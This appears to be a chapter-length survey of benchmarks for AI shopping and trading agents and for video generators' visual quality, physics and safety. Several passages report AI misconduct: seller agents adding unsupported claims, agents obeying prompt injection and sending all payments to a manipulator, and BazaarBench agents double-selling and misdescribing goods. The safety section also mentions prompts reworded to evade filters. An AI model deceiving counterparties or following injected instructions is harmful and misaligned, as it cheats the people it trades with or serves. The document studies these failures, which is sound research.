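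That result is somewhat reassuring, since people who felt tricked would probably have taken the money. But the offer shows only whether the book was worth more than a dollar to them. A reader could be happy to keep a sponsored novel even if they would have enjoyed another one more. The loss is easier to calculate for the traveller who paid twice as much for an equivalent flight, even if they never find out about it.

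## Magentic Marketplace: testing buying and selling agents together

In ACES, only one seller on a page ever rewrote its listing, and the others never responded. In a real market, sellers can use agents too, and thousands of buyers may rely on the same model. Testing one shopper at a time can't show how these agents affect one another.

*Toolflation* (2026) simulated sellers' agents that repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of their software tools, while buyers' agents chose tools based only on those descriptions. The sellers' agents added more and more claims that the tools' output didn't support.

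Buyers can also hurt each other by competing for the same seller. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 agents that each had to hire one of 20 haulage companies every day for a month. In one market, 34 to 38 of the agents chose the same company first on day one. Each choice was sensible by itself because the company was cheap and reliable, but it couldn't carry that many loads. Over the month, the average price in these markets rose by about 80%, and the buyers' average gain halved.

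Those agents used a GPT model, but Claude and Gemini agents had the same favourite. Mixing the three models brought no clear improvement, but showing each company's remaining capacity doubled the customers' gain.

Models don't always make the same choices, though. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same hotel options. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. If one model handled most bookings, its choices would affect what every hotel could charge.

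### A market with 400 agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, simulated both sides of a market. The larger version has 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, and the smaller has 33 and 99. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. A purchase has four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches and gets a list of business names and descriptions.
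2. It messages some of the businesses to ask about prices and extras, such as outdoor seating.
3. A business's agent replies and sends an offer with the items and the price.
4. The customer's agent accepts an offer by paying.

The main measure is consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus what they pay. For each purchase,

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the requested items and add up U over all purchases.

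Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and a table outside. Flautas cost €10 on average, so V is €20.

| Offer | Price | Outdoor table | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €8 | Yes | €20 − €8 = €12 |
| B | €13 | Yes | €20 − €13 = €7 |
| C | €7 | No | €0 − €7 = −€7 |

A test that counted only successful orders would score A and B equally, although B leaves the customer €5 worse off. The measure undervalues C, because a customer who eats the flautas indoors still gets a meal.

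The leading models did better than simple rules such as always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When they received the three best matches without having to search, some came close to the highest possible total surplus. But when the limit on search results rose from 3 to 100, total surplus fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a higher setting.

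### The first offer usually wins

Most agents accepted the first offer they received. Microsoft's online summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports rates of 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100% for GPT-4o. The lowest rate in the paper is 60%, for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it accepted the third offer 13.3% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This figure is rough, because the percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 choices per model and setting. The percentages also don't measure how much customers lost, since a customer who takes the first of three equally good offers loses nothing. Still, a restaurant that knew about the advantage of responding first would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food.

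### Fake awards and hidden instructions

In another test, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it was ordinary persuasion, such as invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. The rest was prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction to the agent.

| Model | Persuasion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
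| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strongest version had some effect |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Sent all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and reviews worked | Sent all payments to the manipulator |

The paper groups GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but Microsoft describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used only false claims, so an agent that ignored every award would do well on it but would overlook restaurants that had really won one.

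### What newer models change

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the first-offer test with 2026 models, so we don't know whether newer agents wait for a second offer. There is more recent evidence on fraud.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 sellers. One dishonest agent ran some of the sellers and replaced any whose reputation collapsed. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took turns as the buyers. When the dishonest agent ran three sellers, they received less than 5% of the revenue, and when it ran nine, they received 10% to 17%. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but they also made fewer bids, about six per round instead of ten.

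Newer models can also commit fraud as sellers. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents and told them to list only items they owned and describe them truthfully. All five models tested still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of GPT-5.4's agreed sales that went through with missing or misdescribed goods rose from 13.9% to 55.5%. For the newer GPT-5.5, it rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

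### Project Deal: trading real belongings

Experiments with simulated customers can't measure whether real people are happy with a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

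Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees carried out the deals from only one all-Opus run, so the comparison between models relies largely on deals that were never carried out.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
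| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same one for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

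Participants rated the deals before learning which run was real. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, and the fairness ratings support this. It is less clear whether people preferred the results they got with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be from about 41% to 78%.

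When an agent gets $2.68 more for an item, the buyer pays $2.68 more, so better bargaining doesn't by itself make the group better off. The advantage may also shrink as more people use the stronger model. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had 11 agents play a game in which the less popular choice wins. A single agent with the stronger model had a small edge, but the edge disappeared when two or three agents used that model. This was a pilot with one pair of models and very few runs.

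### Harm without an agreement

Competition law mostly targets agreements between companies, but Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, modelled a harm that can arise without one. A platform ranks products and awards badges, while sellers write descriptions and bid for better places. Each learns by trial and error what earns it more money. If shopping agents favour products at the top of the page, the platform can profit from selling those places and sellers from buying them. The collusion is "vertical" because the platform and the sellers aren't competitors, and "tacit" because they never communicate.

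The simulation has six sellers and one shopping agent, which is a formula rather than a language model. Consumer surplus is the product's quality minus its price. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, for a surplus of 0.41. The worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32, so its buyer loses 0.12.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Average consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
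| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the actual loss. When the platform ranks by quality, the sellers' persuasion does no harm, because the best sellers earn the most per sale and can spend the most on it. When it ranks by bids, sellers of poor products can buy the top places, where persuasion works best. In a separate test with fixed rankings, the sellers' tactics harmed customers only when the platform ignored quality completely.

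These losses are all simulated and depend heavily on assumptions about the agent. With the published settings, and before any effects of position or persuasion, the agent is only about 6% more likely to choose the best product than the worst. Moving a product from fourth place to first makes it 3.7 times as likely to be chosen. Agents in ACES also favoured certain positions, but most rarely missed a clearly better price. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6, and it nearly vanished with an unbiased agent.

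Affonso didn't observe any real platforms, sellers or shoppers, so the 37.1% isn't an estimate of what people are losing now. Experiments like ACES provide evidence of the agents' biases, but they don't show that platforms and sellers have learned to exploit them together.

### What a market test should report

A market can complete most of its transactions and still serve buyers badly. A test should therefore report at least four things besides task success:

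| Measure | What to report | Example of what task success misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | Value minus price, including losses from failed orders | In the haulage market, customers' gains halved although about 90% of loads found a carrier |
| Who gains | Surplus for buyers, sellers and the platform, and for users of each model | Opus users got better prices than Haiku users |
| Concentration | Each seller's share of the orders | Three haulage companies got 79% of first choices on day one |
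| Resistance to fraud | Completed sales of missing or misdescribed goods, and honest sellers turned away | Instructions to cheat doubled the share of bad sales in BazaarBench, but the completion rate only fell from 86% to 83% |

How buyers and sellers split the surplus from trade matters even if nobody cheats. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), every trader in a simulated electricity market used a language model. Buyers kept bidding high to avoid missing a trade, and sellers took a growing share of the surplus.

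A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

The index is 0.10 for ten sellers with equal shares and 1 for a single seller. On the first day, the haulage market's index was 0.31, or 0.11 when agents could see the remaining capacity. A high index isn't always bad, since one seller may be the best and have enough capacity for everyone.

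Combining such measures into one score can hide conflicts between them. Karten and colleagues average four components, which reward stable prices, fraud avoidance, market survival and agents' profits. Their "welfare" component is the market's survival rate, so a market with stable, high prices could score well even if its customers gain little.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Magentic Marketplace shows how agents behave under one set of rules. Its agents don't learn from earlier purchases, and its businesses can't change their strategy after losing customers. If a platform collected offers for ten minutes and then showed them together, the advantage of responding first might disappear.

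Results can also vary widely under the same rules, so a result from a single simulated market is weak evidence. Ezaki and colleagues compared three kinds of reliability score for the haulage companies, testing each in ten randomly generated markets. At the end of the month, the three most popular companies together had about a third of first choices in some markets and about two-thirds in others, whichever kind of score was used.

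Simulated traders may also behave very differently from people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares agents with the human participants in an earlier experiment. In one version of the market, human buyers earned an average of 1.21 per round and human sellers 2.36. With agents, buyers earned between 1.61 and 6.23, while sellers' results ranged from a loss of 0.82 to a gain of 2.04. This gap matters wherever people and agents trade together, but human results are the wrong comparison for a market run entirely by agents.

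Project Deal used real goods, but its traders were colleagues who volunteered, and nobody was trying to defraud them. A delivery platform could test its rules on real orders, for example by holding back offers for ten minutes and measuring prices, refunds and each restaurant's share of sales. It should compare whole cities instead of individual customers, because sending some customers to a different restaurant also changes waiting times and prices for others nearby.

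## VBench, PhyGround and PVBench: scoring the look and physics of video

A clip of someone pouring water into a glass has no single correct version, so researchers have tried comparing generated clips statistically with real footage, collecting viewers' votes, rating particular qualities and measuring how objects move.

In *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed papers from leading computer-vision conferences. Between 2020 and 2022, the papers concentrated on motion and on keeping frames consistent. By 2024 and 2025, physics and "world models", which predict how an environment will change, had become central topics.

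### Fréchet Video Distance

For years the standard automatic score was Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), introduced by Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*. A network called I3D, which learned to recognise human actions, turns each real or generated clip into a list of numbers called features. Each set of clips then has a mean, μ, and a covariance matrix, S, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance between the two sets is

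FVD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better.

With one feature, S is the square of the standard deviation σ, and the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Suppose the feature measures how much the water splashes, and real clips of pouring have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FVD |
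|---|---|---|---|
| Splashes slightly too much, with normal variety | 6 | 2 | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| Makes the same realistic clip every time | 5 | 0 | 0² + 2² = 4 |

The second generator gets the worse score even if its one clip is perfect, because FVD also rewards variety. A single clip has no variety, so FVD can only score a set of clips. Even two sets of real clips usually have a distance above zero, because a sample gives only a rough estimate of the mean and covariance. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore advise using the same number of clips in every comparison.

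FVD can miss obvious errors in motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) distorted real videos in two ways. They warped every frame of a video identically in one set, so the picture looked bent but steady. In the other, they warped each frame differently and slightly less, which made the video flicker badly. The flickering set got the better (lower) score, 310.52 against 317.10. When the frames in both sets were equally distorted, flicker did raise FVD, but by only 3.6% on a collection of face videos and 35.7% on time-lapse videos of the sky.

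Ge and colleagues blame I3D's features. I3D can recognise "playing saxophone" from the instrument alone, because no other action in its training data includes one, so the player's movements add little information. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned from unlabelled video, one type of flicker raised FVD about five times as much as with I3D's. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into parts and found the same pattern. Appearance accounted for more of the distance than flicker did with I3D's features, but the order was reversed with VideoMAE-v2's.

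Ge and colleagues also generated many motionless clips and, by carefully selecting among them, greatly lowered FVD without adding any motion. Clip length and the details of the calculation cause other problems. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found that FVD barely detects repeated content, and noted that even image compression settings can change the score, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

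### One score for each quality

VBench, published in 2024, replaced the single number with separate scores, including ones for how attractive and sharp the frames are, how smoothly things move, whether the picture flickers and whether the clip matches a simple prompt. A frozen picture never flickers, so VBench also scores the amount of movement.

As generators improved, some of these scores approached their maximum. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VBench-2.0*, call the qualities behind them "superficial faithfulness", because a clip can look convincing and still show something impossible. VBench-2.0 adds 18 measures in five categories, with about 70 prompts for each measure:

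| Category | Example of what a clip should show | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Human fidelity | Hands, faces and bodies with a normal shape | Programs trained to spot deformed bodies |
| Controllability | A river that turns from blue to brown | A model answers questions about the clip |
| Creativity | Variety among 20 clips from the same prompt | A vision network compares style and content |
| Physics | Objects that fall, float or melt as they should | A model answers questions about the clip |
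| Common sense | Food that gets smaller after a bite | A model answers questions about the clip |

For the river, the model answers whether the water is mostly blue at the start, whether it is mostly brown at the end and whether the colour changes. The questions overlap, which helps catch accidental mistakes. In the physics tests, Zheng and colleagues leave out clips whose opening doesn't match the prompt. This keeps failures to follow instructions out of the physics score, but it may mean that two generators are scored on different sets of clips.

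The first results, from early 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's Sora kept people's clothes consistent in 98% of cases but made a requested change of colour, size or texture in only 8%. The other three generators made such changes in 19% to 24% of cases. None followed a multi-scene plot more than about 12% of the time.

Those three generators also did better than Sora on mechanics, but another program had added detail to their prompts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a well-written prompt can lead a generator to a physically plausible result even if the generator has no inherent understanding of physics. If the expanded prompt says that the water level rises in the glass, the generator has to draw the rise but doesn't have to predict it. The physics score then depends partly on the program that rewrote the prompt, much as a coding agent's score depends partly on its harness.

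### What viewers vote for

Public votes on video work like Arena's votes on chat models, except that viewers compare two clips made from the same prompt instead of two replies. Votes can reflect qualities that nobody thought to measure, such as a pleasing camera angle, but they don't record why a viewer chose a clip. If the prettier clip shows liquid pouring into a glass that never fills, many viewers may not notice or mind.

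Zheng and colleagues warn that smooth, attractive clips often seem better overall because looks shape a viewer's first impression. In their tests, HunyuanVideo's clips were visually impressive but scored lower on many measures of structure and content. CogVideoX-1.5 showed the opposite pattern.

| Method | What earns a good score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FVD | A set of clips with features like those of real footage | Flicker, repetition, faults in a single clip |
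| VBench | Sharp, smooth clips that match a simple prompt | Impossible events |
| VBench-2.0 | Correct answers to specific questions | Errors that no question covers |
| Public votes | Clips that viewers prefer | Errors that viewers overlook or forgive |

A company choosing a generator for advertisements may reasonably give votes the most weight, but someone who needs water to behave realistically has to ask people about that directly.

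### PhyGround: asking people about physics

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had people rate eight generators on 13 physical laws covering solid objects, fluids and light. Earlier tests often gave one score for a whole area such as fluids. In a clip of water being poured, the stream may look right while the amount of water changes, so PhyGround scores flow and continuity separately. It also scores how a liquid meets the sides of its container and how the liquid moves when displaced.

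Each of the 250 prompts comes with an image for the first frame. Lin and colleagues rewrote the prompts to state the outcome, so "A ball rolls across a table" became "A ball rolls across a table and reaches the edge, falls off." Without that ending, a generator could avoid the difficult part by letting the ball stop. But like VBench-2.0's expanded prompts, the rewritten prompts don't test whether a generator can predict the outcome.

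Raters watched each clip at least once and scored the two to four laws that applied to it from 1 (completely implausible) to 5 (completely plausible). They also scored how well the clip matched the prompt, whether events happened in a sensible order, and whether objects kept their shape and identity. Lin and colleagues borrowed methods from social science to limit the ways in which people's answers can go wrong:

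| Problem | What Lin and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Tired raters pay less attention | Each person rated about 13 clips on average |
| Earlier clips affect later ratings | Each person saw randomly chosen clips in a random order |
| Raters try to give the answer they think researchers want | The team hid the generators' names and its own hypotheses |
| Some raters click through without thinking | The team removed people with signs of this, such as giving every question the same score |

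In an earlier benchmark, VideoPhy-2, 12 people had rated an average of 1,700 clips each. PhyGround began with 459 raters and kept 352 after the quality checks. These are the average scores they gave, out of 5:

| Generator | Solid objects | Fluids | Light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-27B-A14B | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.12 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.28 |
| OmniWeaving | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
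| Cosmos-14B | 2.81 | 2.98 | 3.38 | 2.91 |
| LTX-2.3-22B | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 2.69 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Cosmos-2B | 2.53 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 2.58 |
| LTX-2-19B | 2.46 | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.56 |

Wan2.2-27B-A14B, an open-weight model, tied with Google's Veo 3.1 overall, but Veo was much better at fluids, so the overall score is a poor guide for someone who wants the clip of pouring. It also measures physics only in part, since half of it comes from the three general questions, including how well the video matches the prompt.

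The ranking hardly depends on who did the rating. Lin and colleagues randomly split the raters in half 100 times, and the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. Individual raters agreed much less, preferring the same clip 73% of the time when two of them compared the same pair and neither called it a tie. Averaging the ratings removes much of this disagreement, but it can't correct a mistake that most people make, such as accepting a reflection that points the wrong way.

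### A judge trained on the ratings

Hundreds of raters are too expensive to hire for every new generator, so Lin and colleagues used the ratings to train an open-weight model judge, PhyJudge-9B. They trained it on clips from seven generators and tested it on the eighth, Veo 3.1. They measured how far the judge's average score, J, was from the average human score, H:

relative bias = |J − H| / H

PhyJudge-9B's bias averaged 3.3% across the questions, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One clip showed a teapot turning in front of a mirror. People gave it 4.4 overall and PhyJudge-9B gave it 4.6, but Gemini gave it 2.2, wrongly judging that the reflection broke the laws of optics.

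A low bias is only limited evidence that the judge agrees with people, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If people score two clips 2 and 4 and the judge scores them 4 and 2, both averages are 3 and the bias is zero, even though the judge ranked the clips in the wrong order. The test also covered only one generator.

The judge's scores depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. People gave the fluid clips an average of 3.57, while Gemini's average was 1.86. When Lin and colleagues added a short list of things to check for each law, Gemini's average rose to 3.29. Also asking it to write out its reasoning lowered the average to 2.84. Two teams could therefore use the same judge on the same clips and report very different physics scores.

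### PVBench: measuring the objects

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *PVBench* to rely less on opinion by measuring the objects in a clip. It has 600 groups of prompts. Each group describes one scene twice, once as text alone and once with an image of the first frame. The team tested six generators both ways, for a total of 12 configurations and about 7,200 videos.

Of the benchmark's 46 scores, 25 concern physics. Most of these come from a procedure with four steps:

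1. Specialised vision programs find an object and follow it from frame to frame.
2. They estimate quantities such as its distance from the camera, size, orientation and speed.
3. Another calculation compares these quantities with a physical law. A dropped ball, for instance, shouldn't bounce back higher than the point it fell from, because that would take extra energy.
4. Fixed thresholds turn the size of the error into a score from 1 to 5, which the team rescales to a maximum of 100.

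Seventeen of the physics scores use only measurements, four use only a model judge, and four combine the two. Materials and changes such as melting are hard to measure from pixels, so they still depend on the judge. These are the results for prompts without an image:

| Generator | Follows the prompt | Visual quality | Geometry | Materials, light and heat | Motion | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
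| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 27.4 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 did best overall, but even it scored only 30 on mechanics, which covers forces, stability, momentum and energy. PhyGround's raters also gave their lowest average scores to solid objects, so human ratings and measurements point to a similar weakness. Wan2.2 followed prompts better than Wan2.1 and made better-looking clips, but scored lower on mechanics.

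Giving a generator a first frame didn't reliably improve its physics. MiniMax H3's visual quality rose from 55.4 to 62.5 with one, but its mechanics score fell from 25.3 to 20.1. The image fixes how the jug and glass look at the start, and the model still has to generate the water's motion.

Chen and colleagues compared the measurements with human judgement by having ten trained people rate each of 375 samples from three generators. The rank correlation between the automatic and human scores was 0.772 overall and ranged from 0.660 to 0.805 across the four areas of physics. The team also compared the measurements with a model judge on the same questions, and found a correlation with human ratings of 0.84 for the measurements and only 0.14 for the judge. The judge had given full marks 73.7% of the time, so its scores did little to distinguish good clips from bad ones.

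The scores also depend on how confident SAM 3, the program that finds the objects, must be before a detection counts. In one check, raising this threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 cut the correlation with human ratings from 0.601 to 0.132. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that agreed best with human ratings, so if they used the same ratings to test the finished system, the reported agreement is somewhat too high.

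When a program's result differs from people's judgments, the reason is also unclear. The program may have detected an error in speed that viewers can't see, or it may have lost track of the ball. Chen and colleagues plan to compare some clips with physics simulations, which would help to distinguish these cases.

### How well do model judges see?

The poor result for the model judge in PVBench came from one set-up. *RoboJudge* offers a broader test. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJudge*, collected 800 generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects, and compared 29 existing model judges with human ratings from 1 to 5. One person rated each video, a second reviewed it and an expert settled the final score. The table shows some of the results, along with those for RoboJudge-9B, a judge that the team trained itself:

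| Judge | Correlation with people: physics | Correlation with people: following instructions | Same physics score as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.451 | 0.584 | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.594 | 0.535 | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 0.709 | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.499 | 0.722 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 | 33.4% |
| PhyJudge-9B | 0.417 | 0.585 | 31.4% |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 0.775 | 43.4% |

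The general models did much better here than the judge in PVBench, but even the best existing judge was only moderately good at judging physics. Picking scores at random would match people 20% of the time. PhyJudge-9B, which had seemed accurate on Veo's clips, did worse on physics than several general models. Robot videos differ from its training data, and Ma and colleagues compared scores clip by clip, so errors couldn't cancel out as they can in an average.

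RoboJudge-9B had the advantage of training on similar videos rated by the same group of people. On VideoPhy-2, which has few robot videos, the correlation between its physics scores and human ratings was only 0.346.

Some of the judges' mistakes were basic. GPT-5.5 missed extra hands and duplicated stickers. VideoScore2, a specialised judge, gave credit for a refrigerator being opened when its door stayed closed. Showing judges more frames hardly helped. They normally saw four frames per second, but GPT-5.5's overall correlation with human judgments was about 0.62 whether it saw two, four or eight.

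Tests with still images suggest that the difficulty is often visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, using text and images. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and they repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. A judge needs the same perceptual skills to tell whether a ball changed direction or a third hand appeared.

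The 73% is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The authors had selected questions that some models got wrong, and 58% of the questions included an image. A model judge sorted the mistakes by cause, though a second judge from another company reached almost the same share, 72%.

Two other benchmarks support the general finding. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to visual perception and only 5% to reasoning. Most of the rest involved things the image implied but didn't show. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports that models are consistently weak on visual questions that people find easy.

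More reasoning may do little to improve a video judge. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently correct answers fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-based tasks but only 3.1 points on vision. In PhyGround, asking Claude Opus 4.7 to explain its scores raised its bias from 13.1% to 29.8%.

### When the judge changes

A benchmark is repeatable if someone can score the same clips later and get the same result. This is hard to guarantee when the judge is a commercial model, because the company can change or withdraw it. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time of the main tests Google had retired it and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A video benchmark that used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its judge would have been getting scores from Gemini 3.6 Flash instead.

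A newer judge isn't necessarily better in every way. Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly better than 3.5 Flash at telling which robot videos had better physics, but its scores were further from the human ones, with average squared error rising from 1.53 to 1.95. Switching a benchmark from one to the other could therefore change a generator's score even if its clips stayed the same. GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.2 at judging physics.

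An open-weight judge avoids this problem, since anyone can keep the same file and run it again. Lin and colleagues released PhyJudge-9B partly for this reason, and Chen and colleagues fixed the version of every program that PVBench uses. But a fixed judge can become outdated when new generators make mistakes that were not in its training data, and developers who can run the judge themselves can train their generators to score well on it.

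Evaluators who need a commercial judge can at least save every clip, instruction and score. They can also keep a few hundred human-rated clips and have each new version of the judge score them. If a new version scores these clips half a point higher than the previous one did, a half-point gain by the next generator probably comes from the change in judge.

### Cartoons and robots

Users sometimes want video that breaks the laws of physics. A script may call for a cartoon character to run off a cliff and hang in the air before falling, and a test of gravity would mark the clip down for following it. This problem isn't rare in benchmarks. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of interactive video models, uses styles such as anime, cartoon and oil painting in 48% of its cases and fantasy scenes in 10%, and it scores physics alongside four other qualities.

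For fiction, a better aim is for the clip to follow the user's rules consistently. PhyGround's stated outcomes could be used to test this. If the prompt says the character hangs in the air for two seconds and then falls, a clip in which they fall at once should lose points, even though it is more realistic. Other checks still apply, since a hat that changes colour for no reason is a mistake in a cartoon too. VBench-2.0 already rewards some impossible content, such as combinations of species, under creativity. The Impossible Videos benchmark goes further and includes prompts for scenes that break physical laws.

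Realistic physics is a sensible default for ordinary scenes, though it also makes fake clips harder to spot. A generator for film-makers should be able to produce both realistic and unrealistic physics, and a single physics score can't show whether it can.

Video for robots must meet stricter standards. Developers hope to use generated video to train robots, or to let a robot predict the result of an action before it acts. If a cup in the video passes through a table, the robot may learn that this is possible. The video must also follow the instruction. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a robot gripper moved plausibly but failed to pack the object, and people gave the video 4 for physics and 2 for following the instruction. In another, a hand completed the task but the objects changed in impossible ways, and the video got 3 for physics and 5 for following the instruction. Several generators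 made plausible motion but often failed the task, which an average of the two scores would hide.

Attractive footage is a poor guide to whether a robot developer can control what happens in it. Ying and colleagues found that physical correctness across 20 interactive models correlated with rendering quality, but not with how well the models obeyed commands. In a test for film-makers, the prompt can fairly say that a ball falls off a table, but a robot also needs the generator to predict whether the ball will fall.

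PVBench estimates the real size of objects because a robot needs it to plan its movements. Few viewers would notice if a 6-centimetre cup were 8 centimetres wide in a generated clip, but a robot that set its grip from the clip would not close its fingers far enough to hold the real cup.

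## T2VSafetyBench: do video generators produce harmful content?

Counting refusals works less well for video generators than for chat models, because a generator can produce a harmful clip from a harmless request. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict". Soldiers standing at a roadblock would satisfy the request, but the generator might return extreme gore.

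A starting image can also change what a written instruction means. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 392 starting images with written instructions. In one pair, the image shows two presidential candidates and the text asks for the two people to hug. The finished clip uses their likenesses to show something that never happened. A filter needs both the image and the text to identify the people and what they will do.

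Video generators can also produce harmful audio. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, asked OpenAI's Sora 2 for a cartoon of a child wearing a shirt that praised a violent online network. According to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the prompt didn't mention audio, but the child in the video also spoke a line of praise. OpenAI says in *Creating with Sora safely* that it set stricter rules for Sora than for still images because of Sora's realism, motion and audio.

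Temporal risk is harmful meaning that arises from the order of video frames, even when each frame is harmless alone. In *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues give the mild example of a Times Square billboard that shows "FU" and then "CK". A filter that checks one frame at a time would miss this.

### Nine generators and 14 kinds of harm

T2VSafetyBench, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, was the first broad safety test for generators that turn text into video. It covers four categories:

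| Category | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|
| Content | Pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content |
| Law and rights | Misuse of public figures' likenesses, discrimination, politically sensitive content, copyright and trademark infringement |
| Society | Illegal activities, misinformation |
| Time | Harmful sequences of actions, harmful transformations, harmful links between elements such as captions |

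Of the 5,151 prompts, Miao and colleagues took or adapted 2,841 from existing collections, including requests by real users. GPT-4 wrote another 1,558, and the remaining 752 came from methods that reword a request to get past filters. Because of cost and the generators' own blocking, the published results cover only 689 prompts, with one clip per prompt from each generator.

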